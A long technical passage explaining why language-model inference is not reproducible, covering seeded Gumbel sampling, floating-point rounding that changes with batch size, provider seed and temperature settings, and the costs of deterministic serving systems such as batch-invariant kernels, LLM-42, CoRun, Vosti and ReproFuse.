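Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model generate the same text if they start with the same context and random number generator state, and if equal contexts give equal logits. The copies also need the same weights, tokenizer and decoding software. Under these conditions, both copies compute the same probabilities, make the same draw and select the same token. Each copy then adds that token to its context and advances its generator by one step, so the contexts and generator states match again for the next token.

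### Sampling by adding noise

The Gumbel-max method, mentioned earlier as a way to sample by adding noise to greedy decoding, gives every token its own random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1. It then computes

$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i), \qquad \text{score}_i = \ln p_i + g_i$$

and selects the token with the highest score. Here is one step with the same three probabilities:

| Token | Probability | ln p | Random number | Noise | Score |
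|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.30 | −0.186 | −0.879 |
| Second | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.80 | 1.500 | 0.296 |
| Third | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.55 | 0.514 | −1.095 |

Sampling selects the second token, although the first is more probable. The same seed gives the same noise, so sampling with that seed selects the second token every time. Other seeds give different noise, and across many seeds the second token is selected 30% of the time.

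The method gives the right probabilities because the highest score belongs to the token with the smallest value of $-\ln(u_i)/p_i$, and these values behave like the times until three independent alarms go off at random, with rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that a particular alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Since these rates sum to one, that chance is the token's probability. In the example, the times are 2.41, 0.74 and 2.99, so the second token has the highest score.

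Software often adds the noise to the temperature-scaled logits instead. This selects the same token, because the scaled logits differ from $\ln p_i$ only by a constant shared by all tokens.

### Why a shared random stream fails in a batch

Reusing a seed can fail to reproduce a request's output on a busy server, even if the logits never vary. Suppose the server uses one generator for all its requests and draws one number per request at each step. With the toy generator and a seed of 42, a request that runs alone gets 0.89 for its first token and 0.76 for its second. If another request runs alongside it, the other request gets 0.76, and the first request gets 0.03 for its second token. With the three probabilities above, its second token changes from the second candidate to the first.

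LMSYS describes PyTorch's standard sampling function, `torch.multinomial`, as inherently nondeterministic when a server batches requests. The server can fix this by giving each request its own random number generator, but it must then store the generator's state and restore it if the request is interrupted.

SGLang's replacement, `multinomial_with_seed`, computes the Gumbel noise for each candidate token by hashing the request's seed and the position in the text, rather than drawing from a stream. A hash function scrambles its inputs into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. The noise for a given token at position 40 is therefore the same whether the request runs alone or with a hundred others.

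Operators should normally give each request its own seed. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, denying the request has a probability of 0.019 and comes last in the list, so the sampler denies any request whose draw is 0.981 or higher. If an operator restarts the generator with the same seed for every request, and that seed's first draw is 0.99, the agent will deny every request with these probabilities. With a new seed for each request, it would deny about one in fifty. Recording the seeds keeps each decision repeatable.

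A fixed seed can also mislead someone who is testing the system. Running a prompt 100 times with one seed may produce 100 identical answers, which would not show what the model does with other seeds.

### What a seed does not fix

A seed fixes the random draws but not the logits, which can drift slightly with the batch. Most drift doesn't change the chosen token. Under greedy decoding, the token changes only if the drift is large enough to close the gap between the two highest logits, and under seeded Gumbel sampling, between the two highest scores after noise is added. In the table above, the second token leads the first by 1.175, so a drift of a thousandth wouldn't change the result.

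However, a long text has many chances for a near-tie between tokens. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again on a server that batched them, and compared the outputs over 512 tokens. In the 80 requests for which they plot results, the two versions usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout. Once one token differed, the texts diverged quickly because every later token depended on a different context.

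Seeded sampling isn't always more sensitive to drift than greedy decoding. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, one with probability $p$ and the other with $1-p$, and drift shifts the difference between their logits by a small amount $\delta$. The shift changes the sampled token for only a small share of seeds, approximately

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

If the tokens are almost exactly tied and $\delta$ is 0.001, seeded sampling changes its choice for about one seed in 4,000, whereas greedy decoding may switch every time. If one token has a probability of 0.99, a shift this small doesn't change the greedy choice, but seeded sampling still changes its choice for about one seed in 100,000. Which method is more reproducible therefore depends on how often the model comes close to a tie.

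To make sampling fully reproducible on GPUs, the operator has to fix both the random draws and the logits. LMSYS combined seeded sampling with kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, and each of its tests then produced only one distinct output. It also used this combination for reinforcement learning, in which a model has to try varied answers to learn which ones earn a reward. Two training runs of Qwen3-8B with a temperature above zero produced identical curves.

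Even if the same input always produces the same logits and the random draws are fixed, an agent can act differently when its surroundings change. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a web page or a database record the same between runs. If the agent retrieves a different document on the second run, the model receives a different context.

### What the providers offer

In November 2023 OpenAI explained how developers could get more consistent output by sending a seed with each request. Each response included a system fingerprint, a code that identified the configuration of OpenAI's servers. If the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched, the outputs would "mostly be identical". OpenAI expected to change its servers' numerical set-up a few times a year, and developers could detect these changes by checking the fingerprint.

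By November 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* listed both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. OpenAI names replacements for several other deprecated settings on the page, but not for these two. For developers who still use the seed, it promises a "best effort" at determinism but doesn't guarantee it.

OpenAI also describes a temperature such as 0.2 as making output "more focused and deterministic". Here "deterministic" means that the probabilities are more concentrated, not that repeated runs give the same output. At a temperature of 0.2, token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.919, 0.071 and 0.009, so unseeded sampling would still pick a token other than the most likely one about once in twelve draws.

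Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has been more cautious about the seed. In 2024, its guide *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warned that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint matched. A later version still calls the seed a preview feature and warns that responses are generally less deterministic when the limit on output length is higher. This is probably because longer responses have more chances to diverge. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, about 90% of 100-token responses would repeat exactly, compared with 37% of 1,000-token responses.

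The newest models mostly continue the move away from temperature settings noted earlier. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither setting is available for those models. With GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, they can use the settings only if they give up reasoning.

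Anthropic's API has no seed setting, and *Create a Message*, its reference page for requests to Claude, no longer lists temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three settings because some values cause the request to fail. The same restriction applies when customers use a Claude model through Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only allowed temperature and 0.99 as the only allowed top-p, and the model doesn't support top-k.

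Developers who use these models can still return the same answer to the same request by storing the first response and reusing it. Users then get reproducible answers even though the model sampled without a known seed. Storing responses doesn't help with new requests, and it doesn't let an investigator rerun the model to check how it produced the stored answer.

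## Why the same prompt gives different answers at temperature zero

If greedy decoding produces two different texts from the same prompt, either the logits differed between the runs or the model received different input. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) called the cause controversial and listed several possibilities, including floating-point arithmetic, unreliable GPU calculations and the model's design. Researchers have since traced much of the variation to rounding errors that change with the number of requests a server handles at once.

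### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), an article from an AI company, gives this example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

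In the standard 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ therefore gives 10²⁰ again, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives zero. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 survives. The order of addition can matter even for ordinary numbers. The article sums 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives, which should add up to zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

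Language models usually run in a much coarser format called BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. In FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, both orders give the same result.

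### Why the order changes

The common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that a GPU splits a long sum among many cores and adds their results in whatever order they finish.

Horace He argues that parallel work and rounding are not enough to cause variation. A GPU runs many cores and rounds its results throughout a matrix multiplication, yet repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times gives bit-identical results every time. The kernels that compute a language model's logits combine their partial sums in a fixed order, as Gond and colleagues also noted.

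However, that order is fixed only for a given batch size. When a batch contains many requests, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When it contains few, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. Suppose one core adds 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in turn and gets 1. If a second core adds the last two numbers first, the total is 1.0078. Each method gives the same result every time, but the two results differ. Real kernels usually keep more precise running totals, so their discrepancies are smaller.

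To show that batch size can change a result, Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, although the mathematically correct answer is the same in both cases. The test exaggerates the effect because it adds huge positive and negative products that mostly cancel.

A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on how many other requests it processes at the same time. Without this property, changes in a server's traffic change the logits. Gond and colleagues list the standard kernels for matrix multiplication and normalisation as not batch-invariant, while a widely used attention kernel is batch-invariant as long as it does not split its sums. The problem can also occur on servers that run on CPUs, where the order of addition can change with the batch.

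Yuan's experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations, because each comparison changes the batch size, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU. Suzuki (2026) reports a more direct test in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. Eight concurrent senders submitted 70 prompts about medical devices, five times each, to a single server running Gemma 4 31B with greedy decoding. With the ordinary kernels, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the model's verdict on whether a document met a requirement varied on 5. With batch-invariant kernels and everything else unchanged, the output never varied. Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic system for this kind of work, but the result agrees with the tests by Thinking Machines and LMSYS.

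### How one near-tie changes the rest of the text

Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the 992 must have split later into at least 72. Someone who compared only the first 100 tokens would have wrongly concluded that the model always gave the same answer.

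Splits like these start with a near-tie. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, with the same text so far, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two logits had shrunk from about 0.125 to almost zero. A single rounding step would explain this shift if the logits lay between 16 and 32, where BF16 numbers are exactly 0.125 apart.

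"Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct for Feynman's birthplace, but the model continues from different words after each, and its next near-tie between tokens may come at a different place. After their first difference, most of Gond's chat responses never matched again for more than a few tokens.

### The same model on twelve set-ups

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy (in percentage points) and output length (in tokens) across these set-ups on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer steps than BF16.

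| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The paper's summary describes these results as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the full range was wider. With 12 set-ups, a standard deviation of 9.15 points means the best and worst scores differed by at least 17 points, or six of the 30 problems. An improvement of that size would normally look like evidence of a better model.

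The two reasoning models' answers varied far more in length than those of the two instruction-tuned models, partly because Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others. Loops may also contribute. Pipis and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in about half of its greedy answers to AIME problems, so a single changed token could decide whether an answer finishes early or repeats until it reaches the limit. This is a conjecture, because Yuan and colleagues measured length but not repetition.

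More precise arithmetic made divergence rarer and later. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave 12 answers to each MATH-500 problem, and at least two of them differed on 99.6% of problems with BF16, 86% with FP16 and 5.8% with FP32. (The paper's main text gives 2.2% for FP32, but an appendix table gives 5.8%.) The first difference came after an average of 65 tokens with BF16 and 1,826 with FP32. Answers still diverged on 24% of the hardest programming problems with FP32, so more precise arithmetic makes rounding errors smaller but does not make them identical.

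### Repeated calls to hosted models

Most users reach a model through a provider's servers and cannot choose the set-up. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) sent the same questions from eight multiple-choice tasks to five hosted models ten times each, with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 points between the best and worst of the ten runs, and no model gave repeatable scores on every task.

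The wording varied more than the answers did. GPT-4o was given 100 college mathematics questions ten times each, with worked examples in the prompt. It never produced the same text in all ten runs of a question, but it chose the same option every time for half of the questions. Longer outputs tended to match less often across runs.

Atil and colleagues could not inspect the providers' servers, but Llama-3-8B gave deterministic output when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations. This suggests that the cause lay in how the providers served the models. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026) found a similar contrast in 4,104 experiments at temperature zero with fixed seeds. Models behind an API reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for locally run models.

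The amount of variation also differs widely between providers. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), three models each wrote 120 exercise plans at temperature zero, 20 for each of six patients or healthy adults. GPT-4.1 wrote 120 different texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 33. These counts treat a changed comma and a changed exercise alike, so they are a poor measure of how often the advice itself changed.

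For most current models, nobody outside the provider can repeat such a test. In October 2026, Suzuki tried to set the temperature to zero on seven commercial models, each reached through two services. Only one, Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at that setting. The others rejected or ignored it, so any variation in their output may come from sampling.

Over five runs in one day, with the same model version and request settings on both services, Claude Haiku 4.5's output varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own API and on 2 of 70 through Amazon's Bedrock. Its verdict changed on four prompts through Anthropic's API and on none through Bedrock. Suzuki doesn't identify the cause, but a company that tested the model on one service could not assume the same repeatability on the other.

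### What batch invariance does not cover

Batch invariance removes the effect of other people's traffic on rounding. The output can still change for other reasons.

| What changes | How it can alter the output | Does batch invariance prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of GPU | Software picks other kernels, and the chips round differently | No |
| Number of GPUs | Each sum splits into a different number of parts | No |
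| Software version | A new version may add in a different order | No |
| Caching and splitting of prompts | Attention adds up its terms in different blocks | Only if the kernels also fix the blocks |
| Speculative decoding | The model processes several tokens at once instead of one | Only if the kernels allow for this too |
| Expert routing | Other users' tokens may compete for part of the model | Not if they compete for space |
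| Model updates | The weights are different | No |

The type of GPU can change a model's output even with batch-invariant kernels. When Suzuki moved a document-checking system from an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 to an Nvidia H100, the verdict changed for 30 of the 650 items whose prompts were identical on both. A second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly, so the difference came from the type of GPU, not random variation on the H100.

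*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) explains why results differ between GPUs. Software libraries choose a different matrix-multiplication kernel for each type of GPU, and the chips' specialised matrix circuits round in ways that Nvidia does not document. Some software also times several kernel settings on the local machine and keeps the fastest. In one test, this search chose the same settings on an A100, an L40S and an H100 for only three of nine matrix sizes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one of the nine, because two settings were almost equally fast. Restarting a server that tunes itself this way could therefore change its output.

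Caching saves time by reusing stored results for text the model has already processed, but it can also change how attention groups its sums. In an example from Thinking Machines, a kernel handles 128 tokens in blocks of 32. Processed together, the tokens fill four blocks. If 80 of them are already cached and the kernel treats the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. Kernels can avoid this by laying out old and new tokens in the same way, and in Suzuki's system, turning the cache off changed none of 776 outputs.

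Splitting long prompts did change outputs in the same system. Suzuki lowered the number of prompt tokens the server could process in one step from 16,600 to 4,096. With eight requests running at once, 122 of the 776 outputs changed in one run and 114 in another. With one request at a time, none changed. The kernels were supposedly batch-invariant, but their results still depended on where the server split each prompt, which depended on which other requests were waiting.

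Speculative decoding raises a similar problem. A small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together. Processing several positions at once can add numbers in a different order than generating one token at a time. None of these experiments isolated the effect of speculative decoding, so it is unclear how much it contributes in practice.

Expert routing can cause variation that has nothing to do with rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. If the server limits how many tokens an expert can take, other users' tokens may fill it, and a token that would have gone there goes to a different expert or to none. Hydari and Iqbal list such load effects as a source of variation in served models. But these effects are not inevitable. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and all 1,000 of its answers about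 Feynman were identical when it ran with batch-invariant kernels.

Providers can also change a model without telling its users, as Oswald, Pérignon and colleagues warn researchers who use language models to produce data. Suzuki tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on two days, and within each day its verdict on every prompt was the same in all five runs. Between the days, its verdict changed on one prompt through one Google service and on two through the other, although the model name stayed the same. An update could explain this, but so could different hardware or a different load.

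Sometimes the prompt itself has changed without the user noticing. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. Cooper and colleagues found that when their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different outputs on GPUs whose outputs would otherwise have matched. They held the date constant before comparing the hardware.

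## Making GPU inference repeatable and what it costs

The simplest way to stop batching from changing the rounding is to process every request alone. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) confirmed that this gives bit-identical results on a fixed set-up. But a server that handles one request at a time wastes most of its capacity. In a test by Gond and colleagues, ten requests in one batch produced 845 tokens per second and eleven produced 931, so the eleventh barely slowed the others. Most work on repeatable inference therefore tries to keep batching without letting it change the result.

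### Sums that do not depend on the batch

Most operations in a language model process each number separately and already give the same result in any batch. Thinking Machines had to replace the kernels only for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which add up many numbers.

Normalisation rescales the row of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of the squares of the row's entries. The batch-invariant kernel gives each row to one core, which computes the whole sum. If there are more rows than cores, each core works through several rows, and no sum changes. If there are fewer, the kernel leaves some cores idle instead of splitting rows between them. This slows inference only slightly, because a small batch runs quickly anyway.

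In matrix multiplication, every number in the output is a sum of products. Kernels divide the output into tiles and assign each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which would leave 50 of the 114 cores idle on the H100 that Gond and colleagues used. To use the idle cores, standard libraries split each sum among several cores, and for very small batches they switch to different hardware instructions. The batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch.

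Attention is harder to make repeatable because its sums run over all the earlier tokens and get longer as the text grows. When the model is generating a single token, there is little other work to share among the cores, so the kernel has to split the sum. It usually picks the number of splits that will fill the GPU. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use four splits of 250 on a quiet server and two of 500 on a busy one. Thinking Machines fixed the size of each split instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens are always divided into splits of 256, 256, 256 and 232.

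The server must then cut long prompts only at those boundaries. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes up to 8,192 prompt tokens per step and uses splits of 2,048 tokens. Normally the server would take the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting that prompt's second split after 144 tokens. In SGLang's deterministic mode, it takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next step.

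### What the fixed kernels cost

Thinking Machines sent 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the standard version.

In Thinking Machines' own test, the matrix multiplication kernel was only about 20% slower than the standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on a matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B and found a peak speed 63% lower. The loss evidently depends heavily on the matrix shape, and probably on the GPU too.

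LMSYS built these kernels into SGLang and reported an average slowdown of 34.35% with the attention software FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3, with individual figures from 24% to 46%. The table lists the number of distinct outputs per prompt in the 50 trials mentioned earlier.

| Attention software | One prompt, varying batch size | Three prompts in mixed batches | Four prompts cut from one long text | Every test in deterministic mode |
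|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 4 | 3, 3, 2 | 5, 8, 18, 2 | 1 |
| FlashAttention 3 | 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 10, 1 | 1 |
| Triton | 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 13, 2 | 1 |

The 34% figure comes from batches of 256 requests submitted together, and it understates the delay on a busy public service, where slower processing also makes requests queue. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on four H100s. Deterministic mode multiplied the time per output token by 1.59 to 6.34 in SGLang and by 2.83 to 10.3 in vLLM.

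### Why reinforcement learning needs exact agreement

LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, which might not have justified so much engineering. Reinforcement learning gave developers a stronger reason to do it. Developers usually generate the model's answers with fast serving software (the sampler) and adjust its weights with other software (the trainer), so the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Training is then no longer on-policy, meaning the answers did not come from exactly the model being trained. Xin and colleagues found that with standard kernels the trainer reproduced only 1.0% to 47.7% of the sampler's token probabilities bit for bit.

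In Thinking Machines' experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. When the sampler and trainer agreed exactly, the measured divergence between them was zero and training ran smoothly. Xin and colleagues likewise saw a standard run collapse and a matched one stay stable. These results come from single runs. Thinking Machines also got smooth training without exact agreement, by reweighting each answer according to the mismatch.

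### Keeping the fast kernels

Gond and colleagues object that batch invariance is stricter than repeatability requires. Most standard kernels are position-invariant, meaning that with a fixed batch size, a request's result does not depend on its place in the batch or on the other requests' contents. A server can therefore keep these kernels if it controls the batch size when repeatability matters.

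Their system, LLM-42, generates first and checks afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with its ordinary kernels, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It runs the same model over those tokens again in a single pass of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the checking pass's token at that point, discards the rest and resumes generating.

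Suppose the fast pass generates "in New York City" as Feynman's birthplace, but the checking pass produces "Queens" after "in". The server keeps "in", adds "Queens" and continues from there, showing the user only checked tokens. It also replaces the fast pass's stored attention data with the checking pass's, since rounding differences in the fast pass's data could affect later tokens.

LLM-42 lets the operator switch checking on for individual requests. When one request in eleven needed repeatable output, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for ordinary SGLang and 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows the whole batch. Even when every request needed checking, LLM-42 was faster than the deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads that Gond and colleagues ran offline. However, each check in the prototype briefly pauses all requests, and the server cannot reuse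 cached text from one turn of a conversation to the next.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The paper suggests that a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, so the two passes do different calculations. LLM-42 was also slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request needed repeatable output. The two teams used different models and set-ups, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but on this evidence LLM-42 is a safer choice when few requests need repeatable output.

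Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids rechecking by keeping batch sizes fixed. It processes each prompt alone and always generates in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. With 32 active requests, one generation step took 32.6 milliseconds in CoRun, compared with 19.4 in standard vLLM and 88.4 in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Across three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the batch-invariant mode.

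Padding wastes computation when the server has few active requests. With only one, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded batch exceeded 64. It therefore suits large offline jobs, such as benchmark runs, better than services with uneven traffic. The repeatability test was small, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer, but it required the probabilities as well as the tokens to match exactly.

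Many fast kernels already add in an order that does not depend on the batch, but the serving software uses the batch size to choose which kernel and settings to run. Detent, a system built by Xin and colleagues, analyses the selection program, finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice, and sets them to constants before the server starts. With settings tuned for the expected traffic, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. With settings tuned for another kind of traffic, it could take 4.17 times as long as with the right ones. The operator also still has to supply kernels that are batch-invariant once selected.

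### Testing more than the batch size

The result can also change if the system splits a prompt, reuses cached text, or reprocesses in one pass text that the model first generated token by token. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference to cover all of these cases. Its definition requires that, for a fixed model and set-up, two requests with the same prompt and sampler state get bit-identical logits at every position that both reach.

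They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. On Llama-3.1-8B with FlashAttention 3, both modes passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, both failed in all four categories:

| What the test changed | vLLM, matching comparisons | SGLang, matching comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 |
| How the server split the prompt | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Reading text at once or generating it token by token | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
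| Use of cached text | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Some layers of Gemma 3 attend only to recent tokens. Qin and colleagues traced some of the failures to FlashAttention 3, which enforces that limit only if the longest text in the batch requires it. Whether the limit is enforced also changes how FlashAttention 3 adds numbers. Requiring identical logits is a strict test, because most small differences would not change the chosen token, but the failures show that turning on a deterministic mode does not guarantee identical logits for every model.

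Qin and colleagues' own server, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching always supply the kernels with the right inputs for a request, and that the kernels perform the same operations on those inputs in the same order. The proof assumes the compiler and GPU work correctly, and it covers repeatability, not whether the logits are right. Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but in simulated work sessions it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the standard modes of both vLLM and SGLang. It runs on one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models.

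### The same bits on different GPUs

All these methods assume the GPU type stays the same. An operator who needs matching output from an A100 and an H100 could use more precise arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32. The higher precision makes differences in output rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and Cooper and colleagues measured the cause of those that remain.

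They recorded the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions. About 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 were below 0.001. For small gaps, the share below a given size is roughly proportional to that size. If $\rho$ is the constant of proportionality and moving to another GPU shifts the gap by $\Delta$, the chance that a token changes is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,|\Delta|$$

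The formula includes a factor of one half because only a shift in one direction reverses the order. If $\rho$ is 0.1, which is within the measured range, the median shift of 0.063 with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic gives about a 0.3% chance of a reversal per token. Roughly 96% of 1,000-token answers would then diverge. With LayerCast, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018, so fewer than one such answer in 1,000 would diverge. Increasing the precision tenfold reduces the number of changes to about a tenth, but never eliminates them.

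Cooper and colleagues' alternative, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition in the model's linear layers, which do most of its matrix multiplication. It chooses kernel settings only from the size of the matrices, without tuning them to the local machine. It also avoids the GPU's specialised matrix circuits, whose rounding differs between generations, and uses ordinary arithmetic units that follow a published standard. In seven test multiplications, ReproFuse produced bit-identical results on an A100, an L40S and an H100, while LayerCast's results never matched on all three.

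In full runs, ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits and converts them inside the kernel. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, only one problem produced different text on different GPUs, and its final answer was the same. The difference came from attention, which ReproFuse does not control. However, ReproFuse does not use the matrix circuits, which are the H100's main advantage, so most layers ran faster on the L40S.

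### What operators can use now

vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as a beta feature. The mode works on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips. vLLM's developers have tested it on several mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their list of tested models also includes Gemma 2, but not Gemma 3, which failed Qin's tests. When several GPUs share a model, they have to add their partial results together. vLLM now fixes the order in which they do so, except for some unusual layer sizes that none of the tested models has.

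SGLang's deterministic mode initially supported only one or two GPUs and did not support mixture-of-experts models. Its current guide, *Deterministic Inference*, includes a mixture-of-experts example, and Xin and colleagues ran the mode on four GPUs. The mode can cache shared prompt prefixes with FlashAttention 3 and Triton, but not with FlashInfer.

Among large developers, DeepSeek has described the most complete system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that are batch-invariant throughout and designed to give bit-identical results in training and inference. For attention, DeepSeek wrote two kernels that add numbers in the same order. One uses a single core per text and the other uses several, so the server can fill idle cores without changing the result. DeepSeek calls the overhead negligible. It is describing its internal systems and does not promise the same repeatability to API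 customers.

These methods all apply to text models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no published evaluation of an equivalent fix for image generators, whose output can also change with the batch.

The overheads in the table come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so they show roughly how large each one is but can't be used to rank them.

| Method | What stays the same | Scope | Measured cost |
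|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | A request's output in any batch | Tested models, including mixture-of-experts; one or several GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times the standard time per token |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | A request's output in any batch | Includes mixture-of-experts; one or several GPUs | 34% more time in offline batches; 1.59 to 6.34 times the standard time per token under load |
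| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Each token's result in any batch, in training and inference | DeepSeek's own systems | "Negligible" for attention, according to DeepSeek |
| LLM-42 | The output of requests marked for checking | No reuse of cached text between turns | 2% lower throughput with one marked request in eleven |
| CoRun | A request's output in any batch | Best with many simultaneous requests | 68% more time per generation step with 32 requests |
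| Detent | A request's output in any batch | Needs suitable kernels and tuning for the expected traffic | 4% to 17% more time per token |
| Vosti | Logits, however the server batches, splits or caches | One GPU; no mixture-of-experts | Slower than SGLang's deterministic mode, faster at generation than vLLM's |
| ReproFuse | Results of linear layers on three types of GPU | Attention not covered | No use of the GPU's matrix circuits; 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

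## What safety-critical settings require

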